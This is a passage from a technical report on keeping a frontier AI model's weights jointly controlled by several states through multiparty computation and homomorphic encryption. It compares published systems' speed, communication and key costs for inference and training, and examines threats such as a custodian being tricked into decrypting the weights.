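BumbleBee, one of the systems that Das and colleagues examined, combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. Its results suggest how much performance is lost without a dealer, but it also ran on CPUs, so part of the gap comes from the hardware. Such differences usually rule out a direct comparison. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results can be compared directly.

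The two parties also need large keys, which a dealer must generate and deliver to them. In FuseFSS, one pass over 64 tokens with LLaMA-7B used up 134 gigabytes of keys, which took the dealer about five seconds to generate. A pass over only 16 tokens still took 5.6 seconds and used up 69 gigabytes. If each new token required as much, a page of 500 tokens would take 46 minutes and use up 34 terabytes of keys.

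Part of the slowdown comes from the computation itself rather than the network. Seo and colleagues ran small image-recognition models on a laptop, first normally and then with CrypTen in a single process that sent no messages. CrypTen took 50 to 200 times as long, because it represents numbers differently and replaces simple functions with long calculations. Running several processes on the same laptop took longer still, and one model's time rose from 0.47 seconds with two parties to 3.3 seconds with five. These models had at most 4.6 million weights and ran on a CPU, so the slowdown may differ for a large model on GPUs.

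In 2024, Sigma ran a model with 13 billion weights under full protection, and no one seems to have fully protected a larger one since. Das and colleagues list two larger models, but neither is a fair exception. One, with 16.4 billion weights, is a mixture of experts that uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. The other has 70 billion weights, and its designers encrypted only part of the computation. Leading unprotected models have more than a trillion weights.

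Das and colleagues estimate what larger models would cost by extending each system's measurements:

| System | 70 billion weights, per token | 405 billion weights, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 2 minutes, 58 GB of messages, 1.4 TB of keys | 6 minutes, 188 GB of messages, 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA | 27 minutes, 21 GB of messages | 2.6 hours, 119 GB of messages |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours, 18 GB of messages | 13 hours, 43 GB of messages |

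An unprotected 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so MPC would be thousands of times slower at best. The estimates for 405 billion weights extrapolate thirtyfold from Sigma's measurements, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A mixture-of-experts model might run faster than its total size suggests, because the parties would compute only with the experts each token uses. But every party would then see which experts were used, which reveals something about the user's text.

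### The distance between the custodians

These studies measured their times on machines that stood next to each other. The owners of a joint model would want their servers far apart, since MPC protects nothing if a single state can seize them all. The *Communications of the ACM* article makes the more general point that the parties have to run in separate "trust domains", such as each organisation's own premises.

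Ma and colleagues ran one pass of BERT-base with FuseFSS in 1.15 seconds. They expect the same pass to take 3.4 seconds over a local network with a round-trip delay of half a millisecond, and 9.9 seconds over a network with a 4-millisecond delay and less bandwidth. Both estimates imply about 1,100 rounds in which each party has to wait for the other. A round trip between London and New York takes roughly 70 milliseconds, so the waiting alone would take about 78 seconds for BERT-base, which has 110 million weights.

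Larger models have more layers, which must run one after another. BERT-base has 12 layers and needs about 93 rounds for each. At that rate, an 80-layer model would wait nearly nine minutes per token for messages to cross the Atlantic. Faster GPUs wouldn't help, because most of the delay is the time light takes to travel through the cable. The delays would be longer still for Australia and Japan, which are among Forethought's founders.

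Bandwidth is easier to buy. Das and colleagues calculate that at 100 megabits per second, the messages for one token of a 70-billion-weight model would take between 24 and 77 minutes to send. Over a dedicated line of 100 gigabits per second, the larger figure falls to about five seconds. The parties can also process many requests in the same rounds of communication, so a joint laboratory could run thousands of documents through a model overnight, but the model would be far too slow for conversation.

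Neighbouring states could place their servers a few milliseconds apart, close to a common border, and keep most of the speed. That would suit a European project better than one with founders on four continents. The owners could instead put all the servers in one building and guard them jointly, but the host state could then seize enough shares to rebuild the weights, which MPC was meant to prevent.

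More parties can take part, at least when the neural network is small. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested inference with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties on eleven cloud servers, simulating both a local network and a long-distance one with a 40-millisecond delay. Nine founders would be fewer than in any of these tests, but none of the tested models was close to the size of a frontier model.

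### What the owners gain

Multiparty computation (MPC) gives the custodians the strict form of consent, in which every computation needs a quorum of them to take part. They can therefore count every pass through the model, and nobody can use it secretly without a quorum's help. A quorum's computers can run the model without the others, so a single broken cable doesn't stop it.

The custodians also no longer depend on any one chipmaker to keep the model secret. A back door in one custodian's processors exposes only that custodian's share, which is useless alone, and no company's signing key can unlock the model. China could run its server on Huawei's chips and the United States on Nvidia's, and neither would have to trust the other's. This works only if the custodians buy from different makers. If six of nine custodians used Intel processors, the US government could in principle collect a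 quorum of shares without asking any of the six.

With an honest majority, the shares are as safe during the computation as in storage, because their secrecy doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. This matters for weights that may have to stay secret for decades, because an opponent could record the traffic now and try to break it later. In practice, designers usually give up some of this certainty by generating random masks from short seeds and encrypting the connections between the parties, both of which rely on ordinary ciphers. Parties that can't assume an honest majority also need unproved assumptions to make their triples, unless they have a dealer.

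Each custodian still has to protect its own computers. The *Communications of the ACM* article notes that MPC tolerates any kind of break-in at the servers of the parties it allows to be corrupt, but does not protect the honest parties' servers. A thief who wants the weights of a 6-of-9 model would therefore attack the six custodians with the weakest security. The custodians could make this harder by processing their shares inside enclaves, which the thief would also have to break.

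The parties can also change their shares regularly. A, B and C could add 10, 20 and 71 to their shares of the weight. These numbers total 101, which counts as zero, so the weight stays 7 while the shares become 71, 9 and 28. A thief who stole A's old share last year and B's and C's new ones today would get 61 + 9 + 28 = 98 instead of 7. To succeed, the thief has to break into enough servers before the next change.

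None of this stops a quorum that agrees to break the rules, because any group with enough shares to run the model can also rebuild the weights.

The custodians would also have to check the software carefully, because mistakes in MPC can look like progress. CrypTen's fast rounding turned out to be insecure. The 2026 study with up to 63 parties replaced a step in the earlier system it built on because that step leaked private data. According to the *Communications of the ACM* article, a few companies that claimed to run complex work efficiently under MPC decrypted part of the data or left part of the processing unencrypted. But a protocol, unlike GPU firmware, can be public, so cryptographers from every member state can look for such faults before the members entrust weights to it.

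The members also need a way to create their shares of the weights. If one developer trained the model normally, that developer has had complete copies and can't prove that it deleted them. The members could avoid this by training under MPC from the first step, but that would take far more computation than running the finished model.

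## Can a model run while its weights stay encrypted?

With MPC, the custodians' computers spend much of their time waiting for one another's messages. Homomorphic encryption (HE) removes most of the waiting because a single computer runs the model and the custodians take part only to decrypt the answer. The largest language models that researchers appear to have run in full under HE have about 8 billion weights. In those experiments, the researchers encrypted the user's prompt but left the weights readable, whereas joint owners need the weights encrypted.

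### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

Most of this work uses CKKS, a scheme that Jung Hee Cheon and three colleagues published in 2017. Its arithmetic is approximate, so decrypted results contain small errors, which neural networks tolerate well.

In a toy version, the secret key is 37 and the computer keeps only remainders after division by one million, the modulus. To encrypt an input of 5, the sender multiplies it by 100 and adds a small random error of 2 to get 502. The sender then picks a random number a and finds the number b for which a × 37 + b leaves a remainder of 502. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Anyone with the key can recover 502 and divide it by 100 to get 5.02. By the same steps, a weight of 7 with an error of −1 becomes 699.

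| | a | b | Remainder of a × 37 + b | Decrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 514,208 | 974,806 | 502 | 5.02 |
| Weight | 268,431 | 68,752 | 699 | 6.99 |
| Input + weight | 782,639 | 43,558 | 1,201 | 12.01 |
| Input × a readable 7 | 599,456 | 823,642 | 3,514 | 35.14 |

A computer can produce the last two rows without the key. It adds ciphertexts by adding their parts. To multiply a ciphertext by an unencrypted 7, it multiplies both parts by 7. The error grows along with the number, from 2 to 14 in the last row.

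Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work. The product contains the key squared, so it has three parts instead of two. The computer converts it back to two parts by key switching, which uses a large public key made for that purpose. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that such steps often account for most of the computation.

Each multiplication also uses up part of the modulus. In the example, 502 × 699 is 350,898, which stands for 35.09 on a scale of 10,000. To return to the old scale, the computer divides the ciphertext by 100, but this shrinks the modulus from one million to 10,000. Multiplying by 5 again would give about 1.75 million, which no longer fits, so the ciphertext can't be multiplied again. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on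 Multi-GPU Systems*, put the usual modulus for a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) at more than 1,600 binary digits. That leaves room for a few dozen multiplications in a row.

After that, the computer has to refresh the ciphertext, which cryptographers call bootstrapping. It in effect decrypts the ciphertext under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and produces a new ciphertext of the same number with a larger modulus. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one refresh takes about 19 milliseconds on an H100, but a model needs a great many of them. In *PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2024), refreshing took 33 of the 93 seconds needed to run a model of only 70 million weights.

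In a real system, the key, a and b are polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients each. This lets a single ciphertext hold 32,768 numbers, and the computer can add or multiply them all at once. It can also rotate them, moving every number a few places along. To multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, it multiplies each diagonal of the matrix by a rotated copy of the list and adds the results. Every rotation needs another key switch. The ciphertext takes about 40 megabytes, while 32,768 unencrypted 16-bit numbers take 64 kilobytes.

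CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers replace activation functions and softmax with polynomials that are accurate within a chosen range. An input outside that range can produce nonsense. Zimerman and colleagues instead trained a 1.4-billion-weight model with a modified softmax that raises each score to the fourth power, which leaves one division to approximate. The model did about as well as the original on most tests. A joint project that trains its own model could make such changes from the start.

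### Systems that hide the prompt

In the usual arrangement, a user encrypts a prompt, a company runs its model on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The company can read its own weights throughout.

In September, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the first open implementation of Llama 3 for this arrangement in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. Their server took 366 seconds on one H100 to process a prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words. They state that they do not protect the weights. The polynomials alone made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 (lower is better). The paper still has only placeholder X's for the encrypted run's perplexity, although in a separate test all three runs predicted the expected next token.

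TurboFHE, published in November, took 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Its programs also treat the weights as readable constants.

Gong and colleagues built AEGIS for longer texts and ran BERT-Base on up to 2,048 tokens with four GPUs. Their system encodes the weights as polynomials to prepare them for CKKS, but this encoding doesn't hide them. Long inputs are very slow to process. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined HE with MPC and a different type of network. It took 77 minutes to process 2,048 tokens on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, which was less than the time reported for AEGIS on four GPUs.

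*ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses BitNet, a type of model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The server can then add, subtract or skip each encrypted number instead of multiplying it, which made matrix multiplication 5.8 to 8 times as fast as in an earlier system. ENSI hides the weights from the user but not from the server.

| System | Model and prompt | Hardware | Time | Weights on the server |
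|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimerman and colleagues | 70 million weights, 128 tokens | One A100 | 93 seconds | Readable |
| AEGIS | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | One A100 | 745 seconds, as listed by You and colleagues | Readable |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 seconds | Readable |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | Readable |
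| TurboFHE | Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 seconds | Readable |

Without encryption, an H100 processes such a prompt in a few hundredths of a second, so even TurboFHE is thousands of times slower. Generating text takes longer still. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) reports 33 seconds per output token for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on eight RTX 4090s, or about four and a half hours for a 500-token page. Later systems process prompts faster and have probably shortened the output time too.

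### The cost of encrypting the weights

Researchers in homomorphic encryption (HE) know that they could encrypt the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypted weights and encrypted prompts as the two common arrangements, and says the choice depends on whether the model's owner is willing to show the weights to the server. Zimerman and colleagues write that the choice affects only speed, but their timed run used unencrypted weights. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) mentions encrypted weights as a possible extension but leaves them out.

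Joint owners can't avoid the extra computation by leaving the prompt unencrypted. Once the computer multiplies the prompt by an encrypted weight, the result is encrypted too, so the computer has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts in every later layer.

In *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS*, Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2025) do encrypted matrix multiplication with the fast routines that computers use for ordinary matrices. If one matrix is unencrypted, the work comes to only one or two ordinary multiplications of similar size. If both are encrypted, it comes to four for very large matrices and eight in general.

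This gives a rough estimate for Llama 3. In Fan and colleagues' implementation, multiplying by the weights took about half the time in a typical layer, 5.65 of 11.12 seconds. If encrypting the weights made that part two to eight times as slow, the model would need 9 to 28 minutes to process the prompt instead of 6. The estimate leaves out additional refreshes, and Fan and colleagues multiply matrices differently from Bae and colleagues. Still, running an ordinary model under HE makes it thousands of times slower, while encrypting the weights as well would probably slow it by a further factor of less than ten.

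Storage may be the bigger obstacle. According to Gong and colleagues, encoding a 16-bit weight for CKKS makes it about 110 times larger. Encryption can double this, since a ciphertext has two polynomials and an encoded number has one. One terabyte of weights could become about 220 terabytes, although weights take less space if the computer uses them when little of the modulus is left. Current systems save memory by encoding readable weights shortly before using them, but a server that can't read the weights couldn't do this.

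Encrypting the weights would also rule out some of the best shortcuts. ENSI's server has to see which weights are zero to skip them. The 4,096-token prompts in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* were feasible because only the last 128 tokens were secret, and the server processed the rest without encryption. If the weights were encrypted, the server would have to process even public text under encryption.

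Nobody seems to have run a transformer with all of its weights encrypted. The nearest case is *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a finished model to a client's private data. It keeps the original weights readable but encrypts the small matrices it adds and trains, along with the final layer, which sorts texts into categories. Zhang and colleagues built on *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024), which divides the weights the same way. They fine-tuned a two-layer model on 16 texts at a time in 650 seconds. *Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Trusted Execution Technology* (2023) lists earlier image-recognition systems that did run encrypted data through encrypted networks, but those networks were an older, simpler type.

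### Decrypting together

The custodians can share the key so that nobody holds all of it. In the toy example, they could split 37 into the random shares 812,440, 361,975 and 825,622, which add up to 37 modulo one million. To decrypt the last ciphertext in the table, each custodian multiplies the ciphertext's a, 599,456, by its own share and publishes the remainder modulo one million. Adding b to the three remainders, 32,640, 85,600 and 61,632, gives 3,514 modulo one million, the same result as with the whole key. This method, called threshold decryption, needs all three custodians in the example, but a version that uses Shamir's method works with a smaller quorum.

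In a real scheme, each custodian adds a small random error to its number before publishing it, because the number would otherwise reveal its share. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that someone who sees decrypted CKKS results can work out the key from the errors left in them. Joint owners would routinely release decrypted answers, so they would have to add enough error to hide the errors already there.

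This arrangement has advantages for the owners that the others lack. The owners exchange one round of messages per token or per answer, so the distance between them hardly matters. Each custodian can keep a copy of the encrypted weights and run the model itself, so a host state can't stop the others by cutting the power. A back door in the GPUs leaks only ciphertexts. The custodians still have to protect the small devices that hold their key shares.

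The custodians could be tricked into decrypting the weights themselves. Whoever runs the computer can skip the model's calculation, send them a ciphertext of the weights and call it an answer. The custodians can't tell the difference, because every ciphertext looks like random numbers. If the operator were also posing as a user, it would receive up to 32,768 weights from each ciphertext. A model with 500 billion weights fills about 15 million such ciphertexts. If the custodians decrypted one ciphertext per token, the operator could disguise them all as 30,000 one-page answers.

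Most HE designs avoid this problem by assuming a semi-honest server. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) is unusually open about this assumption. In that system, the server chooses which ciphertexts the data owner decrypts, and only the assumption that the server is honest rules out abuse. The data owner also decrypts intermediate results, which makes the activation functions easy to calculate but, as the paper acknowledges, can reveal the weights. Joint owners should therefore decrypt only the final answer, even if decrypting intermediate results would save a lot of time.

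The custodians also need to know that the final answer came from the agreed program. *Cerium* (2025), another system for running models under HE, points out that HE doesn't guarantee this. The operator could attach a mathematical proof of correct computation, which the custodians check before they decrypt. But *Maverick* (2026) notes that producing such proofs can take orders of magnitude more work than the original calculation, and so can HE. Proving a calculation done under HE would combine both overheads.

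Repeating the calculation is simpler. HE works on whole numbers, so two computers that run the same program on the same ciphertexts should get exactly the same result. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) reports training a small handwritten-digit network under HE on a CPU and on a GPU. After 100 steps, the decrypted weights were identical. Each custodian could run the model on its own copy and help to decrypt a result only if it matches its own ciphertext. In a 6-of-9 scheme, that would take six times the hardware.

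Random checks would take less computation. After receiving each ciphertext, the custodians could choose at random whether to check it, repeating about one calculation in a hundred before decrypting anything. An operator who submitted 500 false ciphertexts would have a 99.3 percent chance of getting caught and would obtain at most 16 million of the 500 billion weights.

The custodians can also limit what a single decryption reveals. Before decrypting, they multiply the ciphertext by a list that is all zeros except for a single one, which leaves only the number of the chosen token. They round the result to a whole number before releasing it. A vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, so a thief would have to collect about 470 billion tokens to get a terabyte. But the model then has to choose the token under encryption, which is slow because it requires comparing 130,000 encrypted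 scores.

### What has to stay hard

Every ciphertext is an equation with the key as the unknown. Without the errors, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could solve for the key with school algebra. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time once the errors are added and the key has thousands of numbers. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE), and CKKS uses a version with polynomials called Ring-LWE. Solving LWE amounts to finding the point of a lattice, a regular grid in thousands of dimensions, that is nearest to a given point.

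Nobody has proved that Ring-LWE is hard, but experts have been trying to solve it since 2010 without finding an efficient method. Designers choose the polynomials' length so that the best known attack would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. The American standard for encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on a closely related problem, so many researchers study such problems. Joint owners have more at stake than most users because changing the scheme later would not protect copies of the encrypted weights that already exist.

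AI systems found several cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that a model working with one researcher for 60 hours found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based method for digital signatures. The attack doesn't by itself weaken Ring-LWE, because HAWK relies on a different problem, recognising that two lattices are the same grid in different positions. But it does show that experts can examine a lattice scheme for two years and miss a serious flaw. If an attack halved the strength of CKKS, the owners could roughly restore it by doubling the polynomial length, which would make every ciphertext about twice as large, but copies encrypted before then would stay weak.

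In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm can solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. The security of CKKS never depended on this hypothesis. Theorists had used it to argue that some exact lattice problems take exponential time, and those arguments no longer hold, but they didn't cover the approximate problems that encryption depends on. An attacker could in principle rewrite a Ring-LWE problem as a 3-SAT puzzle. For a real key, the puzzle would have millions of variables, and the new algorithm would be useful only if it solved it in fewer than 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which being faster than exponential doesn't guarantee. The result should still lower the owners' confidence somewhat, because most experts had believed the hypothesis after many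 people tried and failed to disprove it, and they believe Ring-LWE is hard for the same kind of reason.

On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that the companies had told the US government about weaknesses their models found, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings, so outsiders can't check whether any concern lattices. Even if the companies are right, the weaknesses could still matter for weights that someone copies now and decrypts in ten years. In a project like Forethought's, the United States might also know more than its partners about how safe the encrypted weights are. The other founders could ask to see any findings on lattices before they let the ciphertexts leave a guarded building.

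## What would it cost to train a frontier model under MPC or encryption?

Whoever trains a model normally holds a readable copy of it, so the custodians might want to train under MPC or HE from the start. With today's methods, a frontier run would take at least several years and more likely centuries. The largest language model that researchers seem to have trained this way has about 355 million weights, and they only fine-tuned it.

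### Why training is harder than inference

Training adds a backward pass, which needs the derivative of every activation function and softmax, the functions that already account for most of the communication in MPC. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports one training step of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with all its weights kept secret and the computation split between two servers on a slow link. The forward pass took 10 minutes and the backward pass took 29.

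A better design can shrink the backward pass. During the forward pass, *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saves the values needed to compute the derivatives, and its backward pass takes about a seventh as many messages as its forward pass. Its task was also easier, because it trained a small set of added weights (an adapter) and left the original ones public.

After the backward pass, the optimizer updates the weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (how strongly the weight affects the error) and one of the gradient's square. It then divides the first by the square root of the second. On shares, the parties have to build division and square roots out of multiplications and comparisons. Updating the roughly 131,000 weights in Xie and colleagues' adapter took 3.3 gigabytes of messages per step, or 25 kilobytes per weight. Division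 and square roots are also difficult under HE. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, a step that updated all the weights of a two-layer model took 424 seconds, including 253 for the optimizer.

Training also needs more numerical precision. VeilTune stores numbers with 16 binary digits after the point, so anything much smaller than 0.000015 becomes zero. In one test, 91 percent of Adam's running averages of squared gradients were below that limit. Adam divides by the square root of these averages, so rounding them to zero makes the update far too large. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues multiply the gradients by 8,192 before the update, and the factor cancels out in the division.

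With large numbers, VeilTune's fast rounding occasionally fails and shifts a result by about four billion. In inference this would spoil one answer, but in training the error stays in Adam's averages and distorts every later step. Xie and colleagues have the parties check for impossibly large gradients, without revealing the gradients themselves, and discard the whole step if they find one. This removed about 10 percent of the steps on short sentences and half of those on longer reviews, with little loss of accuracy. In one test that kept the bad steps, the model's accuracy ended up near chance.

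This remedy would not work for a frontier model. The steps that failed half the time processed only about 3,200 tokens, and a frontier training step processes millions, so practically every step would contain an error. The owners would need exact rounding, which takes more messages.

The work also has to continue for the whole run, with a quorum online throughout. In inference, the custodians can reuse one masked copy of the weights, but training changes the weights at every step, so they need a new mask and a new masked copy each time.

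### What researchers have trained under MPC

SecureML, published in 2017, was among the first systems to train deep networks under MPC, according to *LRD-MPC* (2026). It used additive shares for multiplication and garbled circuits for activation functions. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts a logic circuit and another evaluates it. *CrypTen* (2021) later let programmers train an encrypted network with code much like that for ordinary networks. *CryptGPU* (2021) ran the work of its three servers on GPUs and trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, 36 times as fast as an earlier system.

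In 2018, Martic and colleagues concluded that neither homomorphic encryption nor MPC could train large networks, citing overheads per multiplication of more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for MPC. The MPC figure now looks too low for a whole model because it leaves out softmax and activation functions. Fast MPC systems run models with billions of weights thousands of times slower than unprotected GPUs do.

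Training small networks under MPC has become much faster since then. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. According to *Orca* (Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), the time to train on it fell from years to months, then weeks, then a day. The one-day result comes from *Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022), which trained VGG, an image network with millions of weights, in a little over 24 hours.

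Some of that progress came from shortcuts. Piranha's version of VGG classified 55 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 67 percent after ordinary training. Piranha also revealed some intermediate values. Jawalkar and colleagues report that all earlier systems of this kind rounded insecurely. Their system rounds securely and reached 59.6 percent accuracy in 45 minutes and 69 percent in 112 minutes, but with networks of only thousands of weights. On the same large networks, their system was about seven times as fast as Piranha.

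In VeilTune, the most recent result for language models, Xie and colleagues trained an adapter for RoBERTa-large on 32 film-review sentences averaging 17 tokens each. With two parties and a dealer, training took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of messages per party. The resulting model was 86.4 percent accurate, compared with 86.7 percent without protection. However, VeilTune uses the rounding method that Jawalkar and colleagues call insecure.

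| System | What it trained | Who computes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, 2024 | Image network, thousands of weights | Two parties and a dealer | 45 minutes to 59.6% accuracy |
| Full fine-tuning in *SecP-Tuning*, 2025 | RoBERTa-large, about 355 million weights | Two parties and a dealer | 66 hours |
| VeilTune, 2026 | Adapter for RoBERTa-large, about 131,000 weights | Two parties and a dealer | 2.5 hours |
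| Mihara, 2026 | Image network, about 6,800 weights | One GPU, under HE | 49 minutes |

The three MPC systems in the table assume that nobody cheats. This assumption is riskier in training than in inference, because a party that alters its shares can damage the model itself, and the others might not notice for weeks. In *Spin*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of an honest majority. They trained image networks this way but only ran inference on transformers.

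### What researchers have trained under HE

In *ReBoot*, Pirillo and Colombo (2025) describe earlier work on encrypted training as mostly limited to logistic regression (a simple statistical model) or the last layer of an already trained network. They trained whole networks of a few layers without help from the key's owner. To keep the chains of multiplications short, they gave each block of layers its own error signal instead of passing the error back through the whole network.

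Mihara trained a network of the same kind on a single GPU, with the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state all encrypted. After ten passes over 4,800 images of handwritten digits, it classified 90.35 percent of test images correctly, almost the same as the network trained without encryption. This was not joint control, because one person held the whole key, but custodians could split such a key among themselves for threshold decryption.

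### A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. For illustration, 100,000 GPUs each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second would together do 10<sup>20</sup> per second, and would finish a run of exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table also assumes a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

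| Slowdown | Length of the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | $83 million |
| 13 percent (enclaves, at the level measured inside one server) | 13 days | $94 million |
| 100 times | 3 years | $8 billion |
| 1,000 times | 32 years | $83 billion |
| 10,000 times | 320 years | $830 billion |

The enclave adds a day and a half to training. For MPC and HE, the speed of the best inference systems gives a first estimate. FuseFSS uses two parties with one GPU each and passes 64 tokens through a 7-billion-weight model in 8.9 seconds, so the pair performs about 10<sup>11</sup> useful operations per second. At that rate, 50,000 pairs would need about 600 years to train the model. TurboFHE, the HE system that processed 128 tokens with Llama 3 in 94.5 seconds, would need about 1,500 years, and it leaves the weights readable. Larger batches would make better use of the hardware, but neither estimate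 includes the extra difficulties of training.

### The data exchanged in each step

Faster GPUs would shorten these times, but in MPC the parties would still have to exchange messages. VeilTune's measurements give a rough idea of how much data this involves. On its longest texts, the forward and backward passes together required the parties to exchange 134 gigabytes for about 3,200 tokens and eight layers, or about 5 megabytes per token per layer.

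Suppose the owners train a model shaped like Meta's largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, each 16 times as wide as RoBERTa-large's. If the messages grow in proportion to the width, each token needs about 10 gigabytes of messages per party, and a training step on 10 million tokens needs about 100 petabytes per party. Adam would add 10 petabytes, and publishing a fresh masked copy of the weights would add only 3 terabytes. Without protection, the 100,000 GPUs would finish this step in a quarter of a second, and the run would take about 4 million steps.

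The time to send 100 petabytes depends on where the parties are. If two parties have 50,000 GPUs each in one building, and every GPU has a 400-gigabit network connection, sending the messages for one step takes about 40 seconds. That is roughly 170 times as long as the unprotected step and would stretch the run to more than five years, even if the computation took no time.

The run would be infeasible with the parties on opposite sides of an ocean. A modern transatlantic cable carries around 400 terabits per second, and the project would need all of it for 33 minutes per step, or about 260 years for the run. Waiting for replies would add 22 minutes per step, because VeilTune needs about 150 rounds of messages per layer and each round trip takes about 70 milliseconds. Processing more tokens per step would reduce the number of rounds in the run, but not the amount of data sent per token.

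Xie and colleagues measured how distance affects the time needed to train their small adapter. When they slowed the link from 3 gigabits per second to 200 megabits per second and raised the round-trip delay from 0.8 to 40 milliseconds, the training run took 27.7 hours instead of 2.5.

Function secret sharing, the method used in FuseFSS and Orca, needs fewer messages but far more keys. FuseFSS uses about 2 gigabytes of keys per token with a 7-billion-weight model, so the forward pass alone would need about 20 petabytes of keys for a step of 10 million tokens. The dealer would have to produce and deliver a new set of keys that size for each of the 4 million steps.

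Putting all the parties in one building removes the delay but gives the host state physical access to every share, so the owners would depend on guards and casings, as they would with enclaves.

Putting one site on each side of a common border would be a better compromise, as it is for inference. For training, the connection would need about a thousand pairs of optical fibres, and the thickest cables between data centers contain several thousand fibres. Among Forethought's proposed founders, the only pairs that share a land border are the United States and Canada, and Germany and the Netherlands. The other founders would have to trust that the two neighbours don't combine their shares.

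### Ways to narrow the gap

The custodians could choose a network that is easier to compute on shares. *HD-cos Networks* (2021) proposes the cosine as an activation function, which *SecP-Tuning* shows how to compute with one round of messages. Suppose the secret input is an angle of 50 degrees. Beforehand, a dealer picks a random angle, say 200 degrees, and gives the parties shares of its sine and cosine. The parties publish only the sum, 250 degrees, and use a school formula:

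cos 50° = cos 250° × cos 200° + sin 250° × sin 200° = 0.643

The parties all know the sine and cosine of 250 degrees, so each can multiply its own shares by them without sending anything. The derivative of the cosine is minus the sine, which the parties can calculate from the same published number, so this part of the backward pass needs no messages either. By contrast, each activation in VeilTune requires nearly a kilobyte of communication.

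*SecP-Tuning* uses the trick to replace softmax, which cut a forward pass from 174 seconds to 55. Accuracy hardly changed on two of the tasks for which it reports both versions, but fell from 91.5 to 85.2 percent on restaurant and business reviews. Nobody seems to have trained a frontier model with such substitutes, so owners would risk a lower-quality model. The possible saving is also limited, because softmax and activations account for 70 to 80 percent of VeilTune's messages. Removing them completely would reduce the total by a factor of 3.5 to 5. In the example of two parties in one building, sending the messages would then take one to one and a half years.

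An optimizer better suited to MPC would also help. Muon, which some developers now use instead of Adam, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which are relatively efficient on shares. The parties could also skip the backward pass by making small random changes to the weights and seeing which ones reduce the error, but this is less promising. When Xie and colleagues tried it, training took 929 steps instead of 58 and about 24 times as many messages. They trained only an adapter, and a full model would probably need more steps, because the number generally grows with the number of weights.

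Special chips would speed up HE more than MPC, because HE's running time goes to calculation on one machine. Several companies, including Intel, have been designing such chips with support from DARPA, the American defence research agency. A chip would have to be 1,000 times as fast as an H100 at this work to cut TurboFHE's 1,500 years to a year and a half, and that figure excludes the computation that encrypting the weights would add. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) combines an MPC protocol with trusted hardware. If such hardware replaced the dealer, the owners would again have to trust a chipmaker.

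The owners could also train a smaller model. With a 100-fold slowdown, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes as long as an unprotected run of 10<sup>26</sup>. The smaller model would be weaker, and an openly released model might be just as good.

Protecting only the fine-tuning costs the least. The owners could start from an open model and train a secret adapter on data they don't want to release, such as pooled medical or intelligence records. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a version for a single data owner, who keeps the adapter while a server does the heaviest calculations on encrypted data. With an open base model, joint control would cover only what the adapter adds, since anyone can run the base model. If the owners instead trained their own base model in enclaves, a thief who stole it could fine-tune it without them.

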